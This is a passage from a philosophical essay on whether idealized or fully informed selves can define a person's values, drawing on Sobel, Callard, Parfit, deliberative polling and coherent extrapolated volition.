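The test also gives wrong answers in other cases. People become attached to the town they grew up in, and they would have become attached to a different town if their parents had moved. That attachment is largely independent of its object, but it isn't brainwashing. Conversely, the egoist novel may work only because of what it says and still corrupt its readers. The test rests on the idea that a speaker who could persuade people of anything is an unreliable guide to the truth. That is a good objection when he is talking about arithmetic, but it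 loses much of its force if a person's true values are simply whatever the right kind of reflection would produce, because then there is no independent truth for him to miss.

### What reflection has that parenthood lacks

Reflection is usually less like conversion than these problems may suggest. A man who starts giving to charity because of Peter Singer's drowning child argument can write the argument down, show it to a critic and return to it a year later. If he finds a bad premise, he can drop the conclusion. A new father can't examine months of broken sleep and growing attachment in this way, and he can't undo becoming a parent by rejecting a premise.

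People can also stop reflecting. Someone who dislikes where an argument is heading can put it aside for a while, or ask a friend whether she has started to sound strange. These safeguards work best early on. Later, the values she uses to decide whether to stop may already have changed, and a reader halfway through the egoist novel may no longer see any reason to close it. Some insights also can't be unlearned. A woman who realizes that her best friend has always pitied her won't get the old friendship back by refusing to think about it.

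Small steps that a person can inspect may also add up to a large change, as they do in a long marriage. She might approve of every step yet be horrified by a description of where they lead. Her horror could be a mistake, since she hasn't yet seen the reasons for the change, or it could just as well be a sign that each step was slightly wrong in the same direction.

The greatest difference is that idealization is hypothetical. A woman who asks what she would want after a thousand years of thought doesn't have to live through them. She can hear the answer and refuse to act on it, whereas a parent can't undo becoming one. The right to refuse removes much of the personal risk, but it doesn't make the answer easier to understand, and she loses that protection if an AI acts on her idealized self's wishes without asking her.

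On balance, everyday reflection resembles self-cultivation more than conversion, because people mostly use it to correct mistakes and work out what their existing values require. Idealization is much more like conversion when it adds new experiences and capacities for feeling, or resolves deep conflicts that the person's present values leave open. Full information accounts and CEV typically involve at least some of these changes.

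### Working toward a value one only partly grasps

Deep change may be less alien than Paul's vampire example makes it seem if people can work their way into new values, like Callard's beginner who wants to appreciate wine. In another of her examples, Bill has never liked classical music, but he takes a music appreciation class, listens to a piece every night before bed and subscribes to the symphony. He isn't doing this to relax or impress anyone, and it takes time from things he already enjoys. He couldn't convincingly explain what he hopes to gain. Callard calls this *aspiration* and distinguishes it from self-cultivation.

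Bill acts on a proleptic reason, as Callard used the term in *Proleptic Reasons* (2016). One part of such a reason appeals to a person now, like the hope of a good grade, and the other will become fully clear to them only if they become the person they are trying to be.

Callard uses the idea to answer a dilemma she adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If Bill's love of music follows from values he already has, he hasn't really become anyone new. If it doesn't follow from them, the change seems to be something that happened to him rather than something he did. Callard replies that Bill's early efforts succeed or fail by the standards of the music lover he is trying to become, not those of the person he already is. In her terms, the later self has authority over the earlier one, even though the later self doesn't exist yet.

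This picture is appealing when applied to ideal reflection. The hunter-gatherer Fred who studies for years would be reaching for an understanding he already dimly wanted, rather than tidying up his old opinions or turning into a stranger. But Callard's aspirants do the work themselves, and teachers can only help. If an AI merely calculates what Fred would want after all that study, the actual Fred hasn't aspired to anything, and he may never have wanted to become that man.

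Callard also assumes that the changes she discusses are for the better. She denies that anyone can aspire to be a gangster, because she sees no real value in being one. Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, worries that this makes the account too moralistic. Thomason's counterexample is the band Motörhead, whose singer wanted it to be the dirtiest rock and roll band in the world. The members could practice for that as earnestly as Bill practices listening. The assumption causes a more basic problem for idealization, because deciding whether the reader of the egoist novel is aspiring or going astray requires already knowing whether egoism is a better way to live.

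Aspiration may be hard to recognize even in oneself. Thomason imagines someone who wants to like yoga and can't tell whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself so. People also change without aiming to. Someone who gets up early to exercise, because no other time is free, may discover months later that she has become a morning person. Thomason suspects that philosophers, who tend to plan their lives, overestimate how many changes fit Callard's account. In a *Book Review*, Robert Hartman adds that people are normally responsible only for results they could reasonably have foreseen. If aspirants can't foresee who they will become, it is unclear why they should get credit for the change.

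Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, doubts that such changes need a special kind of reason. He used to hate running, but he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge. As he got fitter, running hurt less, and he noticed new things to enjoy, such as holding his course through fatigue. At each stage he had ordinary reasons to run, and these gradually changed. He points out that people often have only a partial grasp of their goals, even in something as simple as an argument with a friend.

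Katsafanas seems right that many cases of aspiration are less mysterious than Callard suggests. If so, long reflection could also consist of ordinary steps, each reasonable when the person takes it. But he also observes that all of Callard's aspirants have models. Bill, for example, can watch people who love music and try to hear what they hear in it. Nobody has met a person who has finished a thousand years of reflection, so an actual person trying to become that self would have no model.

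### How far does deliberation move people?

The best measurements of deliberation come from politics. In a *deliberative poll*, researchers survey a random sample of people, bring them together to discuss the issues with balanced information, and then survey them again. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, explain that the aim is to learn what the public would think under good conditions, which makes the poll a modest, real version of an idealization. Discussion appears to be essential, because when earlier polls separated the parts of the process, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

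The poll America in One Room brought more than 500 American voters to a hotel in Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. The participants talked in groups of about 13 and put questions to experts who disagreed with one another. Another 844 people answered the surveys but stayed at home. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, followed both groups for more than a year. They scored opinions on 26 proposals that sharply divided the parties, from 0 for the most liberal to 10 for the most conservative.

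| Issue | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |

Over the weekend, the parties' average positions moved closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals, with participants moving left on some issues and right on others. Ten months later, about 70% of the shift on immigration had disappeared, while opinions on health care stayed near their new level. Compared with the control group, however, the weekend seemed to have no lasting effect on participants' positions. They did vote differently from the control group a year after the weekend, which Fishkin and his coauthors attribute to greater political engagement.

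The reversal doesn't show which opinions were better. Perhaps the participants saw the issues clearly in Dallas and lost that clarity during a bitter election campaign, or perhaps the hotel's friendly atmosphere swayed them and they recovered at home. Like the egoist novel, the weekend looks different depending on which self judges it.

People's moral judgments also shift when nobody tries to change them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, a November 2025 study, researchers asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, based on features such as number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these came up twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three of the five sessions, answers to the same question changed between about 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the question.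 Answers changed more often when the choice was harder, and people who took longer to answer were, if anything, slightly less consistent.

Some participants relied increasingly on the feature they thought most important. They may have been working out what they really believed, or tired and looking for a shortcut. The researchers couldn't tell which from the choices alone, and they suggest also asking people for their reasons.

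A brief prompt to reflect may not measurably change people's judgments. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) reports an experiment with 25 scenarios. Some people answered detailed questions about a case before judging it, and others judged it first. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups' judgments in any scenario. They suspect that people weighed the relevant points without being prompted, so the questions would have added little.

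None of these studies tests reflection on the scale that idealization assumes. The longest deliberation lasted a few days, and nobody in it acquired new emotional capacities or learned what dozens of other lives were like. Extrapolating from these results in either direction would be a mistake. The small shifts seen after a conversation or a weekend might accumulate over centuries until little of the original outlook remained. Or later shifts might keep undoing earlier ones, as largely happened after the Dallas voters went home.

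## Can one advisor understand every life a person might lead?

On a full information account, the idealized self must learn what dozens of other lives are like, because it has to compare all the lives open to the actual person. Nobody in these deliberation studies had to do that. In the late 1980s and 1990s, long before Paul wrote about transformative experience, David Velleman, Connie Rosati, Don Loeb and Sobel all questioned whether one mind could do it. Sobel set out his version of the objection in a 1994 article, "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being". Bramble, reviewing Sobel's 2016 book *From Valuing to Value*, calls it the most serious objection in thirty years to subjectivism, the view that things are good for people because people value them.

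Sobel poses a dilemma for idealized advisors. An advisor who hasn't lived a particular life doesn't know what it is like, but one who has lived several may no longer be able to compare them fairly. For example, Martin is thirty and could either enter a strict contemplative monastery or marry Ana, who wants six children. His idealized advisor must judge which life would be better for him.

### Learning what both lives are like

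Suppose the advisor has lived neither life but has read everything about both. It knows that the monks get up at three in the morning, how many of them leave, and what six children cost. If Paul is right, the advisor still doesn't know what thirty years of near silence would be like for Martin, or what it would be like to love those particular children. Sobel thinks this ignorance defeats the purpose of idealizing. In his view, informed desires deserve special trust because the person forms them with what Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of the outcome. An advisor without that forecast may want something for Martin that isn't much like the life he would get.

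The advisor could ask older monks and older fathers, but each would judge by standards his own life has helped form, so their answers wouldn't settle which of them Martin should listen to.

It would be hard for an advisor to live both lives, one after the other, without the first affecting how they experience the second. Ice cream flavors are easier to compare this way. Sobel describes how a careful taster cleanses the palate between flavors, stays about equally hungry and varies the order. His example of the harder case is a first kiss. Someone who has already had many kisses can't find out what a particular kiss would have been like as their first.

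Martin's advisor has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Suppose it starts in the monastery and rates that life at 8. It then moves to the family and rates that life at 4, because after forty years of quiet it can't bear the noise. If it starts with the family, it rates that life at 9 and the monastery at 3, because it spends its years there missing the children. In this example, the advisor prefers whichever life it lived first. With ten possible lives, there would be 10!, or 3,628,800, orders to choose from.

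The useful ratings are the 8 and the 9, which the advisor gave when each life came first. Averaging over the orders gives the monastery 5.5 and the family 6.5, but half of the ratings in those averages are for lives Martin isn't being offered, such as becoming a monk after forty years as a father.

If the advisor needs only those ratings, it could forget each life before starting the next. Sobel considers this the most plausible way for the advisor to gain the experience it needs. But a monk gave the 8 and a father gave the 9, so nobody has yet judged both lives from one standpoint. If the monk would rate family life at 2 and the father would rate the monastery at 3, each prefers his own life by a wide margin.

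Sobel therefore imagines that the forgetting finally wears off, so that the advisor remembers everything from a single standpoint. But remembering a life alongside several others may be very different from living it. The monk was sure that he had given up nothing that mattered. The advisor remembers his certainty but also remembers having six children, so it can hardly feel that certainty as he did. Its preference between the two lives comes from a mixture of memories that Martin will never have, whichever life he chooses.

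The shock of remembering so many lives might also drive the advisor mad. A defender can stipulate that the advisor stays sane, but Sobel worries that anyone similar enough to Martin to speak for him would break down. Loeb raised the more practical doubts that learning enough would take many lifetimes and that repeating experiences could leave the advisor bored, bitter or indifferent. Limiting the advisor to what the science of Martin's day could tell it would make the task easier, but then Martin's good would depend on when he happened to be born.

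One response is that Sobel and Loeb make the advisor too human. An AI's model of a person need not get tired or go mad, and it could have far more memory than any brain. This avoids boredom and breakdown but makes it harder to say why the model should represent Martin. How quickly he tires of things and what he finds unbearable partly determine which lives are better for him. The model has to predict those reactions accurately without having them, so its preferences need some other basis.

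Sobel also worried that an advisor used to a far richer existence might think Martin better off dead, as people sometimes think they would be after a severe brain injury. This problem seems easier to fix. Suppose the advisor's own existence is worth 100, Martin's best life 20, and death 0. Compared with the advisor's existence, Martin's life is a loss of 80, but death is a loss of 100. The advisor would go wrong by measuring the life from 100 and death from 0. Yudkowsky has suggested something similar. People often feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain, and he thinks a consistent advisor would have to judge the outcomes themselves instead of relying on such reactions.

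### A character that can appreciate both

In 1995, Rosati went further and argued that the idea of such an advisor might not make sense. (She also argued that the actual person might not care what the advisor wanted.) Norlin again uses ice cream to explain the problem. A person's tastes stay the same whether they choose licorice or peach, but someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness is deciding which of their sensibilities to cultivate and which to suppress. Normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they are already the right sort of person for it. An advisor able to appreciate both would have to be so "chameleon-like", in Norlin's phrase, that it would have no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

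A monk who hears a child shout outside the chapel experiences it as an interruption to his prayers, whereas the child's father hears his daughter. An advisor who fully appreciates both lives has to know both reactions from the inside, and it is unclear which one it would have when comparing the two lives.

If the advisor took the two points of view in turn, it would need a third character to decide between them. People easily compare chocolate and strawberry by tasting one after the other, but the same person does both tastings and makes the comparison. Martin's advisor would have the monk's character while taking one point of view and the father's while taking the other. Rosati asks where the third character would come from and why its preferences should be the ones that count.

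Rosati may be asking too much of understanding. A good novelist can write a convincing miser and a convincing saint and still know which of them she would rather be, partly because she imagines the miser's pleasure in his money without feeling it so strongly that she wants to be a miser. Norlin points out that Rosati never proves the advisor impossible and shows only that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. Those problems are serious for an advisor who must appreciate every life completely, but they hardly affect one who understands other lives about as well as a novelist does.

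Another response is to ask the advisor only how satisfying each life feels. The advisor's character would then hardly matter, because satisfaction is a feature of the life being judged, and any judge who remembers the lives accurately should rank them about the same way. But Martin may not want the most satisfying life. Suppose that life is that of a cheerful swindler, and Martin, knowing this, still wants nothing to do with it. If it is still the best life for him, his good no longer depends on what he wants, and the full information account has become a form of hedonism.

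In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to Rosati that becoming fully informed would change a person's motives for the better, so the changes don't undermine the advisor's judgment. This is plausible for a tactless man who learns how his remarks hurt his friends. It is less helpful for Martin, because full information would give his advisor some of the monk's motives and some of the father's, and these favor different lives even if both changes are improvements.

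### Asking the advisor to know less

The advisor might not need to know everything. Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments apply only if "full information" means all there is to know about a person's options, rather than roughly all that the person is capable of knowing. He thinks Rosati might accept an account based on the weaker requirement. She herself describes "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

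Elson, in *David Sobel, From Valuing to Value*, draws a related distinction between correcting someone's false beliefs and giving them every true one, which is much more demanding. If a man is about to drink petrol because he thinks it is gin, his apparent reason to drink it disappears once he learns what it is. If that reason would disappear only after he had learned every conceivably relevant fact, it is less obvious that he lacked a reason.

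Sensible people already make big decisions in much this way. If Martin thinks that monks go home for Christmas, somebody can tell him that in this monastery they don't. He can also stay there for a month as a guest and spend a summer helping his sister with her children, and none of this requires an advisor with forty years of someone else's memories.

As a theory of Martin's good, though, the weaker standard has trouble with the choices that Paul writes about. Martin is capable of knowing what a monk's life is like, since he could become a monk, and he is equally capable of knowing what it is like to raise six children. But he can't learn both as someone who came fresh to each would. If the standard includes everything he could learn separately, Sobel's problem returns. If it includes only what he could learn before choosing, it leaves out the central facts about both lives, and the answer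 may depend on whether he stayed at the monastery for one month or six.

Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, drops the information requirement and argues that a person's well-being consists in getting what they actually desire. Philosophers usually add the requirement because they think that desires based on false beliefs don't matter to well-being, and that the absence of a desire doesn't matter either if it is due only to a lack of true beliefs. Murphy rejects both reasons. On his view, no one needs to live Martin's possible lives to define what is good for Martin.

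If only actual desires count and Martin has never felt drawn to prayer, nothing he wants now counts directly in favor of the monastery, even if he would have loved it there. A defender of actual desires can answer that the life will be good for Martin once he is a monk and wants to be one. This seems right, but by then his desires depend on the life he has chosen. Before he chooses, the desires he would have as a monk still favor one life and those he would have as a father favor the other, so the conflict remains even without the advisor.

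### Lives that nobody can rank

Some lives may be impossible to rank. A good definition of "heap" doesn't have to settle exactly how many grains of sand make one, and an account of well-being might also leave some questions open. On this proposal, one life is better for Martin than another only if every suitable version of his advisor agrees that it is. If some versions prefer the monastery and others the family, neither life is better for him.

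The two lives would then be incomparable rather than equal. If they were exactly equal, a small improvement to one, such as better heating in the monks' cells, ought to make it the better choice. But it would be odd for Martin to give up Ana for better heating. Small improvements don't settle the choice between incomparable lives, which fits how such decisions feel. The proposal can still rule out some lives, since every version of the advisor would presumably prefer either of these two to thirty years in prison.

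This problem is more serious the more often the advisors disagree. If they disagree only about a few choices like Martin's, the theory is only slightly weakened, and he can choose either life without making a mistake. But if most of the choices that shape a life also shape the standards for judging it, as Paul's examples suggest, a full information account would not answer most of the questions people might want to use it for.

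Sobel has since looked for a way to avoid collecting every life in one mind. Bramble reports that Sobel, in a postscript to the 1994 article, suggests that a series of comparisons between pairs of possible futures might be enough, without comparing every life with every other. Bramble doubts that anyone could build a reasonably detailed ranking this way. Pairwise comparison helps with close calls. Suppose an advisor can't tell whether life X is better than Y, or Y better than Z, but is sure that X is better than Z. If a win earns two points and a tie earns one, X scores 3, Y scores 2 and Z scores 1, which gives a usable order. Martin's difficulty is different because he has only one pair to compare, and the answer depends on who compares them.

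The postscript also considers rating each life on its own, by how far it satisfies the preferences the person has while living it, so a life might be rated 74 percent satisfied, for example. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* supports a similar approach, arguing that what matters is how a person feels about a life while leading it. It also gives up the idea that a person's preferences between two lives determine which is better for them.

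This would avoid the need for a common standpoint, but scoring lives by percentage favors people who want little. If the monk has ten desires and satisfies nine, his life scores 90 percent. If the father has fifty and satisfies thirty-five, his scores 70, even though he has satisfied far more desires. A pig with a few easily satisfied desires would also score very high. Bramble objects that people's preferences about how their own lives are going are too poorly informed to carry authority if they know little about the other lives they might have led. To meet that objection, the monk would have to learn a good deal about family life, which is what led to the original problem.

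Sobel himself still defends idealization. In his 2009 article he repeats the example of the first kiss in a footnote and adds that he still finds informed desire accounts the most plausible available. King (2019), in *From Valuing to Value*, finds this a little frustrating, because Sobel's book gives a bleak assessment of the chances of specifying idealization in one chapter and then argues in another that it is well motivated. These positions are consistent if the rival theories face worse problems. Sobel presents his case as weighing advantages against disadvantages, and Asarnow, in *Review of David Sobel, From Valuing to Value*, quotes him as "not at all confident that subjective accounts are correct".

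### A parliament of extrapolated selves

Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson considered whether these objections also undermine coherent extrapolated volition. Before an AI can work out what humanity would want, it may have to work out what each person would want, and that looks much like consulting an ideal advisor. They suggest replacing the single advisor with many. An AI would simulate versions of Martin extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, then let some of them vote and trade in a parliament, an idea they adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

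No member of the parliament has to live more than one life, so none needs to forget anything. The parliament also deals with what Sobel called the problem of too many voices. Martin idealized at thirty may give different advice from Martin idealized at fifty, and picking one age looks arbitrary, but a parliament can include both. Yudkowsky, who had always meant to extrapolate a range of possibilities, thinks only the available hardware limits the number of voices.

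Trading works well when the members care about different things. The monks might agree that Martin can marry Ana if he spends two weeks a year on retreat, and the fathers might agree to the retreats because they care much more about the children. Trading works less well when both sides care most about the same decision. A monk who thinks Martin should give his whole life to prayer will not accept two weeks a year instead.

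In that case the result depends on who the members are. Imagine a hundred members who each vote for the life they have led. If the AI happens to extrapolate sixty of them through the monastery, the monastery wins. If it selects members according to how likely Martin is to lead each life, and he is already leaning toward Ana, seventy may be fathers, and the family wins. Muehlhauser and Williamson note that if most of a person's possible lives would drive them insane, most of the voters in a random selection would be insane. Someone has to set the rules for membership, which raises much the same question as Pettigrew's weights for past and future selves.

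Members might also serve their own interests. A monk might vote for the monastery just because he wants more people like himself, and a member who exists only while the debate lasts has a reason to prolong it. If the simulations are detailed enough to have interests of their own, ending them after the vote might also wrong them.

The strongest defense of the parliament is that it only needs to be fairly accurate. Muehlhauser and Williamson treat it as a method for finding out what is good for Martin, whereas philosophers such as Railton were trying to define his good. No member of the parliament knows enough to compare every life, which might make a definition fail but is acceptable in a method.

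A method can be accurate, though, only if there is an independent fact for it to get right. Sobel discusses the philosopher David Enoch's example of telling the time. It makes sense to charge a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a dying battery could not make the watch wrong. Similarly, the parliament can be slightly wrong about Martin's good only if his good is something other than the result of its vote. Muehlhauser and Williamson don't say what else it would be. They do say they would feel better informed about their own values if they knew how such a parliament had voted on them, which seems reasonable even without a theory of well-being.

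### Why knowing heroin would be no reason to take it

Yudkowsky questions whether an advisor should adopt the standpoint of each life at all. If he became addicted to heroin, he says, he would think heroin was a great idea. He doesn't want an AI to treat this as a reason to give him heroin now. The AI should foresee the craving and how strong it would be, but judge it by the values he has today.

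These include his present attitudes to acquiring new desires. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may be happy to acquire a taste for it and have that taste satisfied, so the AI can count the future pleasure in favor of trying pineapple. The same person may not want to acquire a craving for heroin, however well an AI could satisfy it. Yudkowsky contrasts this approach with "direct empathy", in which the advisor takes on a later self's impulses at full strength.

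If this works, it removes most of Sobel's dilemma. Martin's advisor doesn't have to become a monk or a father, because it can predict how Martin would react to each life and judge those predictions by his values at thirty. Since it doesn't live the lives one after another, their order can't distort its judgment, and its preferences come from a definite character. The predictions can also be fairly abstract, which reduces the risk of creating conscious people just to find out what they would want.

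However, the advisor has to evaluate the lives it describes by Martin's present values, and those may not settle much. Suppose it tells him that as a monk he would feel deep peace in the night prayers. If he has never felt anything similar, he may have no settled view of how much that peace is worth. The advisor could work out what he would think if he understood it better, but if he could understand it only by becoming a monk, the advisor would have to rely on the monk's judgment after all. The heroin example hides this difficulty because most people already know enough about addiction to reject it.

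Heroin also ruins addicts' health, loses them friends and often leaves them wishing they could stop, so an artificial case without these side effects is more revealing. Suppose a safe, free drug would make a woman care about little except taking it. She now rates life on the drug at 3 and her present life at 5, but once on the drug she would rate that life at 10. These ratings match those in the earlier example of the woman deciding whether to have a child. An advisor that goes by present ratings will tell both women to stay as they are, while one that goes by how each life feels to the person leading it, as *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* recommends, will tell both to go ahead.

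Most people would want to treat the two women differently, and Yudkowsky's approach allows this if the women's own values do. The prospective mother may dislike the idea of parenthood but still respect the way love for a child changes people, while regarding the drug as a trap. An advisor could then give some weight to the judgment she would have as a mother and none to the judgment she would have while taking the drug. Similarly, Martin might trust what he would think after a year as a novice, but not after a year in which the monks deprived him of sleep and constantly told him that God had chosen him.

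This makes the advisor only as open to new values as the person it advises. Suppose another man thinks tenderness is weakness. He would distrust any later self who had learned to be tender, and would put fatherhood in the same class as heroin if he heard it might soften him. His advisor could tell him exactly how much he would come to love his children, but he would judge this by his present values and take it as a warning.

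## Is the idealized self the same person?

The man who thinks tenderness is weakness might even deny that the doting father in his advisor's prediction is him. "That isn't me" is often just an angry way to reject a future, but it could be literally true. If it is, his advisor has predicted how much a different person would love that person's own children.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a person at one time numerically identical to a person at another, and they developed their theories for people who exist at both times. An idealized self usually never exists. Martin, for example, will never have a thousand years to choose between the monastery and Ana. Still, people often talk about hypothetical versions of each other, and someone who says that Ana would have made a good surgeon means Ana herself. The philosopher Saul Kripke made a similar point about Richard Nixon. If we imagine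 that Nixon lost the 1968 election, the loser we imagine is Nixon, because the story is about him.

A better-informed Martin can therefore be Martin simply because we are asking about him, but only if he could have become that well informed and survived the change. "If Martin were a violin" doesn't describe anything that could have happened to him, and some idealizations may require almost as great a change. Which changes he could survive depends on what a person is.

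### The same animal and the same story

On the biological view, a person is a human animal and lasts as long as that animal stays alive, however much her memory and character change. The patient with severe dementia is therefore the woman who signed the directive, and an altruist remains the same person after she reads the egoist novel and stops helping people.

On this view, a computer program can't be Martin, however closely it imitates him, because it isn't an animal. It could still predict what the animal would want after more thought, just as a simulated storm helps forecasters without being a real storm. That makes sense for another ten years of thinking. But probably no human animal could hold the memories of a hundred different lives, so beyond some point there is no possible Martin whose wants the program could predict.

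On a narrative view, such as the philosopher Marya Schechtman's, experiences belong to one person's life when that person can fit them into an intelligible story about it. The hunter-gatherer Fred might manage this after his years of study. He could explain how he met his teachers, what first made him doubt his people's beliefs and why he kept going. Sobel's advisor would find this harder, because it would have lived as a monk, forgotten that life, lived as a father and then remembered both, and neither life's story would lead to the other.

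Such stories also depend on who tells them. A convert may describe his youth as a long search for God, while his old friends describe the same years as the time before they lost him. Someone can also lose track of their own story without ceasing to exist. In *Self to Self*, Velleman (2020) discusses people in an identity crisis, who say they no longer know who they are. They still know their names, and nobody doubts that they are the same individuals. Velleman thinks philosophers sometimes confuse the qualities central to a person's sense of self with whatever makes them one person over time. If he is right, Martin could lose every quality he prides himself on and still be the same person.

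Velleman proposes that people's past and future selves are those they can think of from the inside, as the "I" of a memory or a plan. A woman who plans to phone her sister tomorrow pictures making the call, and expects the person who makes it to remember the plan. An idealized Martin would remember Martin's life from the inside. But Martin can't make plans for the idealized self to carry out, because it will never exist, so the link runs in only one direction.

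### Ten stages of reflection

Psychological theories of identity more readily allow a person to survive outside their original body. They go back to John Locke, who held roughly that a person extends as far into the past as their memories do. Thomas Reid objected with the story of an old general who remembers capturing an enemy flag as a young officer but has forgotten being flogged as a boy for robbing an orchard. When he captured the flag, he still remembered the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general isn't the boy. This is a contradiction, because the first two claims imply that all three are the same man.

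Parfit handled the case of the general by distinguishing psychological connectedness, which consists of direct links, from psychological continuity, which is an overlapping chain of strong connections. The general has few direct links with the boy, but the two are continuous because each is strongly connected to the officer.

Long reflection could separate a person from their idealized self in the same way. Suppose Martin reflects in stages, and each stage preserves 90 percent of the psychological connections from the stage before. After n stages, 0.9ⁿ of his original connections remain.

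| Stages of reflection | Original connections remaining |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 7 | 48% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |

Parfit put the threshold for a strong connection at half the number of direct links that normally hold from one day to the next. If Martin starts with that normal number, the sixth stage, at 53 percent, is still strongly connected to him, but the seventh isn't. But each stage is strongly connected to the next, so Martin is psychologically continuous with the tenth stage and even the hundredth.

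The calculation assumes that all connections count equally, that each has the same chance of lasting through any stage, and that Martin never regains one he has lost. It also leaves out the new connections he forms. Real minds are probably less uniform. If no argument could weaken 30 percent of his connections, such as his love for his sister, and the other 70 percent shrank by a tenth at each stage, he would still have about 54 percent after ten stages and would never fall below 30 percent. But if losing his faith also meant losing his friends, his daily habits and his plans, the total could fall much faster.

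Ordinary lives follow a similar pattern. A woman of seventy may share few memories and hardly any aims with the girl she was at six, and nobody concludes that the girl has died. Parfit held that continuity and connectedness are what matter in survival, and that once we know how much of each there is, nothing remains to discover about whether this is really the same person. *reasons for persons*, a short essay that mostly agrees with him, points out that if Parfit is right, most people are very wrong about something very familiar, because they feel sure that the tenth Martin either is Martin or isn't. For Parfit, the complete answer is that the tenth Martin has 35 percent of the original connections and an unbroken chain back to the first, and a yes or no would only add a decision about how to use the name.

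### When reflection branches

In the earlier example of the two books, a reader who began with the altruistic one ended up mostly selfish, and a reader who began with the egoistic one ended up mostly generous. Suppose an AI simulates the same woman, *a*, reading them in both orders, which produces *b* and *c*. Both are continuous with her. They can't both be identical to her, because

if a = b and a = c, then b = c,

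and *b* and *c* are plainly two. They could sit in the same parliament of extrapolated selves and vote against each other.

In Parfit's own example, a surgeon puts each half of a man's brain into a different body, and both patients wake up with his memories and character. The man can't be both of them, and nothing favors one over the other. Yet if only one half had survived the operation, most people who accept a psychological theory of identity would say that he had survived. It would be odd if he died because the second transplant also succeeded. Parfit concluded that the man keeps what matters in survival even though, strictly speaking, neither patient is him.

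A defender of identity can add a rule that a continuous successor is the same person only if there is no other. But then whether a simulation is Martin depends on whether somebody has started a second one, which seems to have nothing to do with the first.

The contradiction arises only when both successors exist. If nobody runs the simulations, *b* and *c* are two ways the woman might have turned out, like Ana the surgeon and Ana the lawyer. Each can be her in a different possible course of events, but then "her idealized self" doesn't pick out anyone in particular. Similarly, if Ana had painted her kitchen, it would still be her kitchen, but it might be yellow or blue.

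### A brain the size of a galaxy

Because full information would take far more memory than any human has, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its ideal world, where intricate patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines computing something he has no concept for. It tells him, a little doubtfully, that the result is something like happiness, and compares it to abstract jazz. When he asks whether any of this is conscious, it says the nearest short answer is no. Carlsmith could choose a world of happy puppies playing in the grass instead, but the being warns him that this would be a dreadful mistake.

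On the biological view, the giant clearly isn't Carlsmith, since it isn't a human animal. The psychological view is harder to apply because the giant may not have lost anything. Suppose Carlsmith has a million memories, and the giant keeps them all and adds a trillion of its own. All his memories survive, but they make up only about a millionth of the giant's, perhaps a smaller share than a single childhood afternoon takes up in an ordinary adult's memory. The table above counts only what reflection removes, so by that measure he would have survived perfectly.

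Carlsmith accepts that the giant might not be him, but doubts that this would matter to a theory of idealized values. What is valuable relative to him could still depend on the giant's attitudes, and the relation that matters between them might be some form of psychological continuity. The branching cases give some support to this separation of identity from authority, because in them continuity can hold where identity fails.

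Continuity alone is easy to satisfy, however. Parfit imagined a surgeon who changes a man's memories and character a little at a time until he has those of Napoleon. If each step is small enough, a chain of strong connections links the man to a copy of Napoleon's mind. A similar chain could link Carlsmith to the giant, or to a being that only wants paperclips. Parfit also asked whether the connections had the right kind of cause, and a defender of idealization could say that learning is a better cause than surgery. That is plausible, but it brings back the problem of telling insight from corruption, which continuity can't solve.

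### Jim, after his operation

Philosophers usually test such theories against their own intuitions, but Strohminger and Nichols (2014) collected other people's in *The essential moral self*. In the first of five studies, 148 Americans read about Jim, an accountant whose doctors replace part of his damaged brain with stock tissue. Each participant read one version, in which Jim was either unchanged or had lost one of the following: his ability to recognize objects, his memories of his life, his desires or his moral conscience. Participants then rated whether the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The averages were 2.3 when he was unchanged, 2.7 when he couldn't recognize objects, 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience.

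In another study, 209 people rated how much someone would change, from 0 to 100 percent, after taking a pill that permanently removed a single trait. Moral traits averaged 61 percent, personality traits 52, desires 40, memories 39 and perceptual abilities 38. Among the memories, forgetting how to ride a bike scored 20 and forgetting one's commute 22, but losing traumatic memories scored 66. So people give some connections more weight than others, whereas the 90 percent calculation counts them all equally. By their standards, an idealized self with new moral views would differ from the actual person much more than one who had only forgotten the way to work.

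Moral traits also came first when 318 people judged what a soul would take into a new body. In a study of reincarnation, 118 people chose which of two traits was more likely to survive into the next life. When each trait was an option, they picked honesty 89 percent of the time and creativity, the most popular nonmoral trait, 47 percent. When 79 people imagined meeting an old friend after forty years, they again rated moral changes as affecting the friend's true self the most. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists Feldman and Wong's successful 2025 replication of this work.

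### Better or worse

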